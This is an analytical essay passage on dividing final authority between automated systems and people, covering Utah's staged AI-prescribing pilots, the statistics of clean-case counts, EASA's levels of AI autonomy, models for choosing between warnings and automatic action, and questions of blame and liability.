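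Recording the reason for an override helps designers correct a bad limit. If nurses on one ward confirm the same dose of the same drug 400 times a month, the soft limit is probably too low for that ward. But having to explain at the time can discourage necessary overrides as well as careless ones. The machine should automatically record the time, the command and the relevant readings, and people can explain the override afterwards. The NRC's one-hour deadline also lets people act first and explain later. The airline association IATA planned to add measures of TCAS compliance to its shared flight-data system in 2025 so that airlines could monitor how their crews respond.

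Finally, an override needs a defined end. TCAS announces "clear of conflict", after which the pilots return to the controller's clearance. The controller resumes responsibility for separating the aircraft only after acknowledging the crew's report that they have returned or are returning to that clearance. Without that exchange, pilots and controller might each assume the other was keeping the aircraft apart.

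An override that nobody ends can leave people without protection. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 flights over 14 days and found that 696 had spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no resolution advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, although equipment faults probably explain aircraft that stayed in it for several days. The display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so pilots may not notice the missing advisories. A nurse who bypasses a pump's drug library for one urgent dose creates the same problem if the pump stays in that mode, because the next nurse to change the rate will not be warned of a mistake.

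## Granting authority in stages

Caps, approval requirements and override rules set how much authority a system has now, but someone also has to decide when to give it more. In a staged grant, a system starts with little or no effect on anyone and gains authority as people check its decisions. Utah is testing this approach with software that prescribes acne treatments. European aviation regulators are also writing rules based on levels of authority, but they define the levels differently.

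### From silent trial to sampling

A full sequence has five stages and a rule for going back.

| Stage | What the system does | What people do | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Makes decisions that nobody sees at the time | Compare them later with what clinicians decided | It affects nobody |
| Advice | Shows a clinician its suggestion | Decide the case themselves | It does harm only if the clinician follows it |
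| Approval of every case | Prepares a decision | Approve or reject it before it takes effect | It does harm if the reviewer misses it |
| Review after the fact | Acts | Check every decision later | It reaches the patient, though a quick review may limit the harm |
| Sampling | Acts | Check a share of the decisions | It usually goes unseen unless someone reports it |

A silent trial is the safest way to find errors. The London trial exposed a mammography scorer's outdated threshold before it affected any patient. But a silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the system's output, so the advice stage is still necessary.

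The largest change comes when the system starts to act without approval, because people can then correct its decisions only after they take effect. Checking every decision afterwards takes doctors about as long as approving it beforehand, so this step mainly saves patients time. Doctors' work falls only when they start checking a sample of decisions instead of all of them.

### Utah's acne pilot

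Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and an industry's regulator can together suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, while the office gathers evidence on whether the rule should change. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office first tests the product itself and tries to make it fail. These tests can reveal some of the errors that a silent trial would, but they use invented patients instead of real ones.

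Nolla Health announced its pilot of AI prescribing for acne on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The state's general description of such pilots, in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some ways. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over "hundreds of cases" and miss no hard stops, conditions that require it to refuse or refer a patient. Physicians then review its decisions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of them each month.

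The AI may treat only acne, and only with creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. Its hard stops include patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time.

A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach sends the pilot program back to the first stage. The company must report the incident within 24 hours, and physicians must again approve every prescription. The office's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

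### What a run of good cases can show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%, because a clean run would be unlikely if the true rate were any higher. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

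When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | First stage of the acne pilot |
| 250 | 1.2% | First stage of Utah's earlier renewal pilot |
| 500 | 0.6% | First two stages of the acne pilot |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | First two stages of the renewal pilot |
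| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | Neither pilot |

The same rule gives the three billion flight hours that engineers would need to test an airliner's controller by flying it. A company that issued 500 prescriptions a day would need more than 16 years to reach three million. If one failure occurs, many more cases are then needed to show the same level of safety. A single failure in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

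These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only 40% of failures, as reviewers sometimes do, a clean record over 500 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Some failures also can't be seen in the record when a physician reads it. A bad skin reaction, for example, may start weeks after the prescription, so the office needs to follow patients as well as count approvals.

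Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Among 10,000 patients, it would allow up to 60 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a cream that irritates the skin or does not work, but not if it means a birth defect. The short list of treatments protects patients by limiting how bad a failure can be, which the 500 cases cannot do.

### Agreement with physicians

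During the first stage, physicians block the bad prescriptions they notice, so the office sees few harms. It relies instead on how often the AI and the physicians agree, which can be misleading. Suppose physicians would refuse treatment to 3 of every 100 patients. An AI that approved treatment for everyone would agree with them 97% of the time, enough to pass a 95% test, even though it missed every case the physicians would refuse.

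Utah has two protections against this. In the renewal pilot, the company must report agreement separately for the requests the AI accepts and those it denies. In the acne pilot, the AI must not miss any hard stops. But the sample size for hard stops is the number of patients who should have triggered one. If only 20 of 500 patients should have, catching all 20 shows only that the AI probably misses fewer than about 14% of such cases. The office could easily test many more by entering invented patients who are pregnant or have severe acne into the test version.

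A stricter pass mark helps more when more decisions are checked. In a pilot in which Legion Health's chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions, the chatbot must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If physicians would disagree with the chatbot on 3% of requests in the long run, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and would almost certainly fail the second.

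### Results from the renewal pilot

Utah's first pilot program for AI prescribing began in December 2025 with the company Doctronic. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of more than 170 drugs. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Before deciding, it checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and overdue laboratory tests.

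The office and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It calls for physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review every decision for the next 1,000 after it is made, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures for judging the AI, such as how often it agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum scores.

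About three months after launch, a licensed clinician still had to authorise every request, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but that described the last stage of the plan.

By then, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with clinicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit on purpose, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and help in several languages.

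The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical licensing board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the AI tended to be too cautious, though it gives no figures for either finding. Matching the agreement between clinicians is a reasonable goal, but if two clinicians agree on 90% of cases, an AI could match that rate and still make dangerous mistakes in the other 10%. These are encouraging early results for an AI whose decisions a clinician must approve, but they provide little evidence of what it would do alone.

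The original count of 250 patients was also small for such a long list of drugs, averaging fewer than 1.5 patients per drug. If a blood thinner made up 0.5% of requests, there would be a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients took it. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because a good record with allergy tablets no longer allows the AI to renew heart drugs without prior approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

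### The physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the state's AI policy office could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

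The department's reply is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension. It is weaker on the later stages, when physicians will no longer see most renewals. The department promised that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before advancing, but did not say what results would be enough.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to treating renewals as a low-risk administrative task. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued that a renewal often requires judging whether the patient's condition has changed, a test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. Doctronic's AI is supposed to ask about all of these, but much of what it learns depends on the patient, who may not mention a symptom that a doctor would notice. A physician who approves renewals from the same record could miss the same symptom, so high agreement between the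 physician and the AI would not rule out such omissions.

TechRepublic also describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before its launch. In its proposal, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI matched the clinician's treatment plan 99.2% of the time and invented no clinical facts. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of invented facts could still be as high as 0.6%. The study also tested a different task from the pilot's. An AI that can decide how to treat a new complaint may not be able to tell when a long-standing treatment has stopped being safe.

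The state has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board, and says that clinical experts review each proposal before approval. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Why samples miss rare harms

Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them seriously harmful, and physicians check a random 10%. On average, the first harmful prescription they see will be the tenth to occur, and they have a 28% chance of seeing none of the 12 in the first year. With a 5% sample, the first one they see will on average be the twentieth.

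Sampling works much better for common errors. If the share of wrong prescriptions rises from 2% to 8%, a monthly sample of 100 will contain about eight wrong ones instead of two, and physicians will probably notice within a month or two.

The office also needs reports from patients and pharmacists to find rare harms. The state requires physicians to review every reported adverse event in the acne pilot, and pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a physician. These channels work for a rash or an obviously wrong dose. They may miss slow, symptomless damage, such as declining kidney function, because nobody connects it with the prescription.

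Doctronic's agreement also calls for a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI referred to a physician. This analysis can show whether the AI refers too many patients, but to find patients it should have referred and didn't, physicians need to review the renewals it approved by itself.

### When the model changes

A count of clean cases is evidence about the version that handled them. An update can correct one error and introduce another. A new version of a mammography scorer, for example, changed which cancers fell into each score band. If a company treats 200 patients a month and updates its model every month, no version will handle more than 200 cases, so the upper limit for each will never fall below 1.5%.

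Doctronic's proposal provides for regularly updating its safety settings and using clinical outcomes to train the AI. But its review stages count patients "processed through the system" without counting them separately for each version. An updated version could therefore keep authority granted to an earlier one.

Restarting the count after every change to the model is the safest rule, but it would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake and could discourage a company from fixing a dangerous fault. A company could instead run the new version on stored cases and have physicians read every case in which its decision differs from the old version's. If the old version had no failures in 500 cases and the new one makes the same decision in all 500, the upper limits on the old version's failure rate and on the rate of differing decisions are each 0.6%. Adding them gives a failure rate of at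 most about 1.2% for the new version, so the company keeps only some of its earlier evidence.

This works well for software that reads a photograph, but less well for a chatbot, because the new version may ask questions whose answers are not in the stored patient records. After an update that changes the conversation, the AI should therefore need approval for every case again for a time.

### A rule for going back

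A severe event is a clear reason to withdraw authority, but a gradual decline in performance needs a numerical trigger. Suppose physicians check 100 of the AI's prescriptions a month, and must go back to approving every prescription if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this will happen unnecessarily in about 8% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will happen in 88% of them. A false alarm leads to some extra reviewing, so the trigger can be fairly sensitive.

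People should choose the trigger before the AI starts work, when nobody yet depends on it. Doctronic's agreement gives the office strong powers but leaves more to officials' judgement about when to use them. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

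A company also needs enough physicians to go back to approving every prescription. If it has staff to check 100 of 1,000 prescriptions a month, going back multiplies their work by ten. Acne patients can usually wait a few days, but someone who has run out of a blood thinner may not be able to, so a renewal company needs reserve physicians or a cap on how many patients the AI serves.

### Aviation's levels

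EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that it defines its levels by what the AI does and what is left for the human user. Level 0, below the three main levels, is for software that collects and analyses information without any link to a decision.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human user does | What EASA's guidance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Supports analysis or a decision | Decides | Evidence that the AI works reliably in stated conditions, and explanations that suit the user |
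| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically | Works with the AI and oversees it | Principles for designing how people and the AI work together |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no live intervention | May be remote or absent | Draft guidance on operations without a user present |

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI, and it does not set a number of successful cases for each level. A tool needs its own formal approval if people rely on its output without an independent check, but it may not need one if someone independently checks everything it produces. An applicant also has to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the AI copes with unusual situations, and that the human role is workable. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

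EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, refined the guidance on level 1 and added level 2. The proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

Concept papers are guidance, so EASA is turning them into rules through a separate process, RMT.0742. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. EASA plans to issue general rules, along with accepted ways of complying with them in each part of aviation. Comments on the third concept paper closed on 12 August 2026, and in September EASA was still presenting both that paper and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.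 The rules for Level 3 were therefore unfinished, and its description was still a draft.

### Counting cases or dividing roles

Utah's stages are based on how many of the AI's decisions people have checked, and the AI's task stays the same while the checking becomes lighter. EASA instead assigns levels by who decides and who supervises, much as the NRC, in Part 53, sorts reactors by whether their safety depends on an operator. A pilot's assistant could therefore complete a million flights and remain at level 1 if its role didn't change.

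| | Utah's pilots | EASA's levels |
|---|---|---|
| What defines a stage | Number of cases, agreement with physicians and missed hard stops | The AI's role and the user's role |
| What changes at the next stage | When physicians check decisions, and how many they check | Who decides, and whether anyone supervises live |
| When most evidence arrives | During use on real patients | Before approval, with monitoring afterwards |
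| Main weakness | Small counts cannot rule out rare harms | The levels do not show how much evidence is enough |

Each approach suits its field fairly well. Acne prescriptions are common, mistakes with a mild cream are usually reversible, and invented test cases cannot cover every way patients describe their skin. An airliner's controller might cause a disaster once in a million flights, and a trial of a few hundred flights would almost certainly miss it. Aviation must therefore rely more on how engineers design and test the system before it carries passengers.

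Utah's first stage corresponds roughly to level 1 on EASA's scale, since the physician decides. Once the AI sends a prescription without approval, a physician who reads it a week later cannot intervene in time, although a pharmacist might. This arrangement is closer to level 3 than to level 2. Moving from checking every decision afterwards to checking a sample would not change the level, because the AI decides in both cases.

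The acne pilot's most important step therefore comes at the 101st patient, when prior approval is no longer required. A perfect record over the first 100 patients would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Utah could follow EASA in requiring more evidence for this step than for the next one, for example by running a silent trial on several thousand past cases before the first patient or by keeping prior approval until the 500th. EASA could adopt Utah's published counts and automatic return to full review, especially for level 2 systems whose errors are frequent enough to measure.

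## Where final authority should sit in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine share no rule for who has final authority. For each function, engineers and regulators have separately settled who or what acts if nobody intervenes, who can stop the action, who can resume normal operation, and how much time there is to decide.

| Function | Who acts by default | Who can stop it | Who can resume | Time to decide |
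|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | The protection system | Nobody, once it has begun | Operators, after reviewing the cause | Seconds |
| Emergency reactor cooling | The automatic system | Operators, once the coolant meets set conditions | Operators | Minutes |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision (TCAS) | The pilot or autopilot, following the machine's instruction | The pilot, in a few exceptional cases | The controller, once the crew reports returning to its clearance | About 35 seconds |
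| Pulling a fighter away from the ground (Auto GCAS) | The machine | The pilot, with a paddle or a hard push on the stick | The pilot, when the machine hands back control | Under a second |
| Nose-down trim on the redesigned 737 MAX | The software, once per event | The pilots | The software, after the measured angle has fallen | Longer than before, because the software limits the total movement |
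| Insulin dosing | The algorithm | The patient, or the pump if glucose falls too low | The patient or the algorithm | Minutes to hours |
| Recall after a mammogram in the MASAI trial | Nobody, until a radiologist decides | A radiologist | A radiologist | Days |
| Acne prescription in Utah, after the first 100 patients | The AI | Possibly a pharmacist, and a physician only afterwards | A physician, with a new prescription | Hours to days |

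The machine usually acts or gives the instruction when a person would have only seconds, and usually waits for a person to decide when there are days. Utah's acne prescriptions are an exception, since a physician would have time to approve each one.

The power to stop and the power to resume can belong to different parties, so anyone who says "the human" or "the machine" should have final authority has to specify which power they mean.

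### The case for a person having the last word

US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary. This gives authority to someone who is on board, shares the passengers' danger and can respond to events the rule-writers did not foresee.

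Legal authority does not always come with physical control, since the captain of an A320 cannot exceed its hard limits in normal operation.

Bye makes the most general argument for keeping a person involved, which is that designers always make assumptions, some will turn out to be false, and someone has to deal with the consequences. A list of known failures can't answer this argument, because the operator is there to handle the failures nobody anticipated. Bye cites the 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when designers trust technology too much and fail to account for people.

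But the argument supports only having a person who can act, not letting that person overrule every automatic action. Operators also have the least training for unforeseen situations, and their instruments may mislead them, as happened at Three Mile Island.

Bye suggests the "wild idea" of keeping operators alert when they mostly monitor by having a language model, which tends to make things up, give them good and bad advice in random order. The experiment on checking emissions figures gives some reason to doubt this would work, since workers who saw errors early were no better at catching later ones. A plant would also need a way to keep the bad advice from taking effect.

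Even Bye allows that a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable in a satellite, deep underground in a remote place or on the moon, because the worst accident would do less harm there. For ordinary industrial plants, Bye expects some human oversight to remain necessary.

### The case for machines where people are too slow

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to argue that a machine must sometimes take authority without human permission. In one of their two driving examples, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. A computer could either sound a warning or apply the brakes.

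Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that a warned driver brakes in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probability of preventing an accident is

*dbr* with a warning, and *db* with automatic braking.

With *d* at 98%, *b* at 99% and *r* at 90%, a warning prevents 87% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 97%. Automatic braking cannot do worse than a warning on this measure, because *r* cannot exceed 1.

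False alarms are equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, whereas needless braking may cause a collision from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond, but automatic braking needs no human reaction time. Auto GCAS also waits until the last second before pulling up, which it can do because it doesn't need the pilot to react.

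In the other example, a driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The computer could warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when the computer is wrong, hard protection also blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still make under soft protection.

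Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. They suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Auto GCAS is like the automatic braking, since it pulls up for a pilot who has not done so, while an A320's flight limits are like the lane-change protection. The computer in the experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be less accepting of a real system.

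The analysis also conflicts with a strict reading of the law. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this meant a person must always be in control, the convention would prohibit automatic emergency braking.

### A model of the choice

Automatic action can prevent more accidents and still be unjustified, because needless actions also do harm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real when the machine detects it, *M* the harm from a miss, and *F* the harm from a needless action. Suppose a warned person responds to a real danger correctly and in time with probability *r*, and never acts on a false alarm.

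The expected cost of a warning is *p*(1 − *r*)*M*, and the expected cost of automatic action is (1 − *p*)*F*. Automatic action is therefore better when

*p* > *F*/[*F* + (1 − *r*)*M*]

This is the threshold rule for cancer scores, except that the person's response reduces the harm from a miss. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a needless action does 1 unit, and *r* is 90%, automatic action is better when the probability of danger is above about 1%. If a needless action does 500 units of harm, that threshold rises to about 83%.

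| Cost of a needless action | Person responds 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 20 | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 500 | 50% | 83% | 98% |

A reactor shutdown belongs near the top of the table because a needless one mostly just loses electricity production. Boeing's engineers treated an unwanted MCAS command as if it belonged there too, but repeated commands could crash the aircraft. If a needless action does as much harm as failing to act when needed, the threshold at a 90% response rate is 91%, and a single faulty sensor provides far less certainty than that.

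Procedural limits can therefore change who should have authority. Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, which made a needless command less harmful and automatic action easier to justify. Similarly, Utah's short list of acne creams reduces the harm from a wrong prescription.

The model overstates the warned person's performance by assuming that they ignore every false alarm. If they act on a share *w* of false alarms, (1 − *w*)*F* replaces *F* in the formula. With *F* at 500 and *w* at one-half, the threshold falls from 83% to 71%. If they act on every alarm, the threshold falls to zero. The person then prevents no needless actions and still misses some necessary ones, so the machine might as well act by itself.

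A machine that acts unless a person cancels can do better than one that only warns or one that acts with no veto. Suppose the person cancels 80% of needless actions in time, but also cancels 2% of necessary ones by mistake. With *F* at 500, the veto design has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between 56% and 95%. A warning is better below that range, and automatic action without a veto is better above it. At 70%, the expected losses are 44 with a veto, 70 with a warning and 150 with no human involvement. The advantage disappears if there is too little time to cancel.

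The results are only as reliable as the estimates. Designers may know the cost of an unnecessary reactor shutdown quite well, but *r* comes from tests in which people often expect the alarm, and *p* can change when a hospital replaces its scanners. If a plausible change in one of these estimates would reverse the answer, the designer needs better evidence or a way to make mistakes less serious.

### Dividing authority in advance

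In the model, the best design depends on the action, which suggests dividing authority by type of action instead of giving it all to one side. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose dividing it by risk. AI would have full authority over routine, low-risk tasks such as data entry. For moderate-risk tasks, it would propose decisions under human supervision. For high-risk tasks, such as controlling a surgical robot, it would only support the person making the final decision.

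Risk alone is a poor guide to who should have final authority. A reactor shutdown is among the highest-risk functions in any industry, so Liu and Xu's rule would make the protection system wait for an operator. A better rule would also depend on how much time there is, how much harm a needless action does and who has the better information. The protection system would then shut down the reactor, and people would decide when to restart it. A surgeon would still approve an incision, because there is usually time to check and nobody can undo a cut.

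Settling the division of authority in advance also saves time and prevents conflicts like the one at Überlingen, where two crews followed different rules. However, a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. Emergency exceptions, like the one for departing from a reactor's licence, partly address this problem.

When rules divide authority between operators and automated systems in advance, the people who write the rules hold much of the final authority. At Boeing, those people were engineers whose assumptions about pilots went largely unchallenged. Regulators therefore have to examine the rules, including the evidence for each assumed response time, and revise them after incidents.

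A machine can arguably be under human control even if nobody can veto its actions as they happen, though some will disagree. Liu and Xu describe an account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that leaves room for this. It requires that the mechanism producing an action respond to reasons for and against it, and that someone own that mechanism. A reactor's protection system could arguably meet both conditions, since engineers choose the pressure at which it acts for reasons they can defend, and the company that runs the plant answers for it. Liu and Xu themselves, however, want people to keep the power to reject AI outputs in crucial choices.

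### Nuclear weapons as the extreme case

A decision to launch nuclear weapons, like a decision to shut down a reactor, must be made very quickly, but a launch is irreversible and there is no safe state to default to. Here a "miss" means failing to launch before incoming missiles destroy some of the country's own missiles. If a needless launch is 100 times as bad as a miss, the model favors automatic launch only when the warning is at least 99.9% likely to be right, even if the person who would otherwise decide responds correctly only 90% of the time. Nobody can show that a warning system is that reliable, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test it on.

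In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false and told his superiors so.

The argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an attack could kill a country's leaders before they could respond, which might tempt an enemy to strike first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that event, although by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to take the last step. Missile submarines that can survive an attack serve the same purpose without requiring a quick decision.

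In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitment nor the 2024 statement.

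These are political commitments, and none includes a way to verify compliance. The 2022 wording covers the information that leaders receive, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI's assessment would satisfy the Biden and Xi statement, but might have no independent way to check whether an attack was real.

### The person who takes the blame

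Giving a person final authority also makes them easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main nuclear example is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it "primarily" to human error in a front-page headline. Yet a clogged filter had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the plant down to fix it. Workers had cut corners when testing and documenting valves, as they had been directed to do. The control room lacked direct readings that the operators needed. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but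 argues that the focus on them hid the decisions of managers, designers and regulators.

Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. The pilots suddenly had full authority over an aircraft they did not understand, and they stalled it. Handing control back to a person when the data become unreliable is reasonable only if the person can use that control.

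Criminal law can have the same effect. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, although it had designed the safety driver's job. The driver, who was partly to blame, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Inagaki and Sheridan reach a similar conclusion from their analysis of reaction times. They write that when people have too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame them merely because they had full authority. This applies equally to a pilot with four seconds to diagnose a fault and a doctor who must approve 60 cases an hour.

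### What the person is there to do

Designers and regulators should settle what a person is there to do before deciding how much power that person needs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers often skip this step, a mistake the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who lacks that weakness, and expect the strengths of both. But the combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias and loss of skill.

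Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine jobs that a person might do. The last column of the table infers what each job requires.

| Job | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and cases that do not fit the rule | Power to change the decision |
| Resilience | Keep the process safe when the system fails | Power to stop it or take over |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the reasons |
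| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Time to listen to them |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real influence over it |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has acted | Often only a presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Power to withhold approval |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Only employment |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Knowledge of how it works |

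Only some of these jobs require final authority. A nurse who explains an AI's prescription to a patient does valuable work without the power to change it. A reactor operator whose job is to provide resilience needs a shutdown switch but does not have to approve each movement of the control rods.

The jobs can also conflict. A radiologist who reads quickly to clear a backlog does little to slow decisions down, and someone employed mainly to take responsibility may have no time to correct errors. Ben Green's warning that human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms applies most directly when an agency promises that a person will correct errors but provides only someone to take the blame.

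Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state the job of the person working with the machine and then regulate the whole system, including the equipment, training and working conditions. Their examples of successful regulation come from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They do not argue for or against giving any particular decision to a machine.

### Who is liable when a machine decides

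A machine cannot pay compensation, so the law has to decide which of the people and companies behind it must pay. In aviation and nuclear power, the law partly settles this before any accident happens. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate passengers injured in accidents on international flights, up to about $200,000 each, without proof that it was at fault and regardless of whether the pilot or the autopilot made the mistake. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to carry insurance that covers anyone liable for a nuclear accident, including suppliers.

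Medicine relies more on proving negligence, which is harder when a doctor and a program have both contributed to a decision. A doctor who approves an AI's mistake may be liable for failing to catch it. If the AI acted alone, the patient may have to claim against its developer or the hospital that chose it. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for its failures. Utah's agreement with Nolla bans liability disclaimers for a similar purpose.

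A new EU directive will soon give European patients another route to compensation. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system can claim without proving negligence. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will still generally have to show that the system was defective, and a system with a reasonable threshold will miss some cases without being defective.

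Liability rules also influence who gets authority. Crootof and colleagues note that these rules can encourage or discourage keeping a person in the loop. If approval by a doctor shifts liability away from the developer, the developer has a reason to keep a doctor in the process even when the doctor catches almost no errors. A better rule would hold the doctor responsible for errors that a competent reviewer could have caught in the time available, and the developer and hospital responsible for the rest. The developer and hospital would then have a reason to measure what reviewers can catch.

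### The US plan for autonomous reactors

The US Department of Energy is funding work that could move more authority over nuclear plants to AI. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran, a senior department official, presented its plans at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025. One slide gave an estimate of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations".

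The Department of Energy's published plans are more cautious. The nuclear section of its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* contains no such figure. It proposes using AI to design, license, build and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows", and aims to cut operating costs by more than half. In a March 2026 funding call, the department asked for systems that interpret plant data, detect anomalies and recommend preventive action, mainly for small reactors. It required human oversight, but also encouraged applicants to demonstrate "autonomous reactors". Vilim (2026), in *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative*, summarises the goal as reducing staff while preserving safety and human oversight.

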